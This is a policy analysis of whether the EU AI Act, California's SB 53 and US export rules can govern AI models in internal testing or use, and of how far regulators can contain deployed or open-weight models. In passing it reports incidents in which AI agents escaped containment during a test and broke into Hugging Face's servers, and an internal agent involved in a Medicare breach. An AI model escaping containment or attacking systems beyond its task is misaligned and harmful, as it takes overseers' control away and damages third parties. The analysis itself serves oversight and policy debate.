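The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) applies to providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. Several other provisions matter for a model under test:

- Article 3 leaves out of the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".
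- Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Recital 97, in the preamble, treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

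#### The Commission's position

The Commission told Tech Policy Press that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". In its view, the lifecycle begins when the main training run starts and ends when the provider retires the model (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

This argument is strong if the company has released the model, even if the incident happened earlier. A duty to assess a model's risks before release would mean little if it didn't cover what the model did in testing. The argument is much weaker for an experimental model that the company never releases, because the company may never become that model's provider.

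#### The lawyers' objections

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing things on the market and putting them into service. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing. Constantin reported that other lawyers argue the research exemption puts testing outside the Act.

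The Commission could reply that breaking into a real company's servers is not laboratory testing. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A test that deliberately gives an agent open internet access fits that definition better than one in which the agent escapes. OpenAI could say it meant to test the agents that attacked Hugging Face in a closed environment, but it would be odd if a developer got more legal protection because its containment had failed.

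#### The case for covering internal use

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act already covers most internal deployment. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union", so the development stage would end when staff started using the system for their work. Pistillo also reads the exemption for science narrowly, comparing it with EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from research aimed at improving a product. By that standard, studying a deliberately flawed model in isolation would be exempt, but using a model to improve the company's next one would not.

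Pistillo accepts that this is unsettled and that the Act probably does not cover testing before any deployment, internal or external. His reading would therefore be more useful to the Commission in a case like the Medicare breach, in which OpenAI had given an internal agent a research task, than in the Hugging Face hack, which happened during a test. The Commission would also need a connection to Europe, such as staff in an EU office who use the system or its output.

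If the exemptions are read too narrowly, a rule aimed at OpenAI's agents could also create paperwork for a university laboratory. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the scientific exemptions already don't fit how researchers work, and proposes amendments to provide more certainty.

#### What the Commission could order

Even if the Act applies, restricting the model's availability in the EU has no effect when the model isn't available there. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and is using another. Pandit suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until the company fixes the problem. The Commission could request such safeguards under Article 93, but it could not enter a data centre in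 Texas to check that they were in place.

#### Duties elsewhere that reach internal use

California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and report the risks of using models internally, but it doesn't let officials stop that use. The SAFE draft in Congress would require testing before internal use begins. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also doesn't depend on a model being released.

The US export-control order of June 2026 limited internal use, but only by Anthropic's foreign employees. A restriction based on nationality is poorly suited to containing an agent, because the agent is just as likely to escape when an American engineer is using it.

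### How much partial control achieves

Supporters of these measures can reply that a government doesn't need to reach every copy, because most people use AI through a few companies and data centres. Computing power, at least, is concentrated. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had more than 60% of the global cloud infrastructure market. Epoch AI found that about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked that year was in the United States.

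Hosting companies can cut off some access to open-weight models, but not all. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs about 671 gigabytes of memory, roughly ten times what a powerful laptop has. Most people therefore use the full model through a hosting company, which can remove it. However, smaller versions run on a laptop, and one rented machine running the model is easy to miss among a cloud company's millions.

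Stopping only some users can still prevent a disaster. Suppose that 20 people would try to make a nerve agent with the model's help, and that each has an independent 5% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If removing the model from popular sites stops half of them, the chance falls to 40%, and if it stops 18, to about 10%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the people most able to make a nerve agent may also be the best at finding a copy.

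Regulators have only partial control over foreign models, and it works best when the developer wants to keep its customers. OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that the service could return to Italy, while DeepSeek, at least at first, denied that the Italian regulator had any authority over it. Blocking a service, as Italy did, would stop many casual users, but chip controls would do nothing about a dangerous model that was already in use.

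A model used only inside a company is technically the easiest to stop, because nobody else has a copy. The developer can shut it down within minutes, and so could the cloud company that owns the servers. But the leading American developers mostly run such models in the United States, where federal officials would have to rely on a disputed reading of export law or persuade the company to stop. The EU's AI Office has broader legal powers, but they may not cover these models, and it has no inspectors where the models run.
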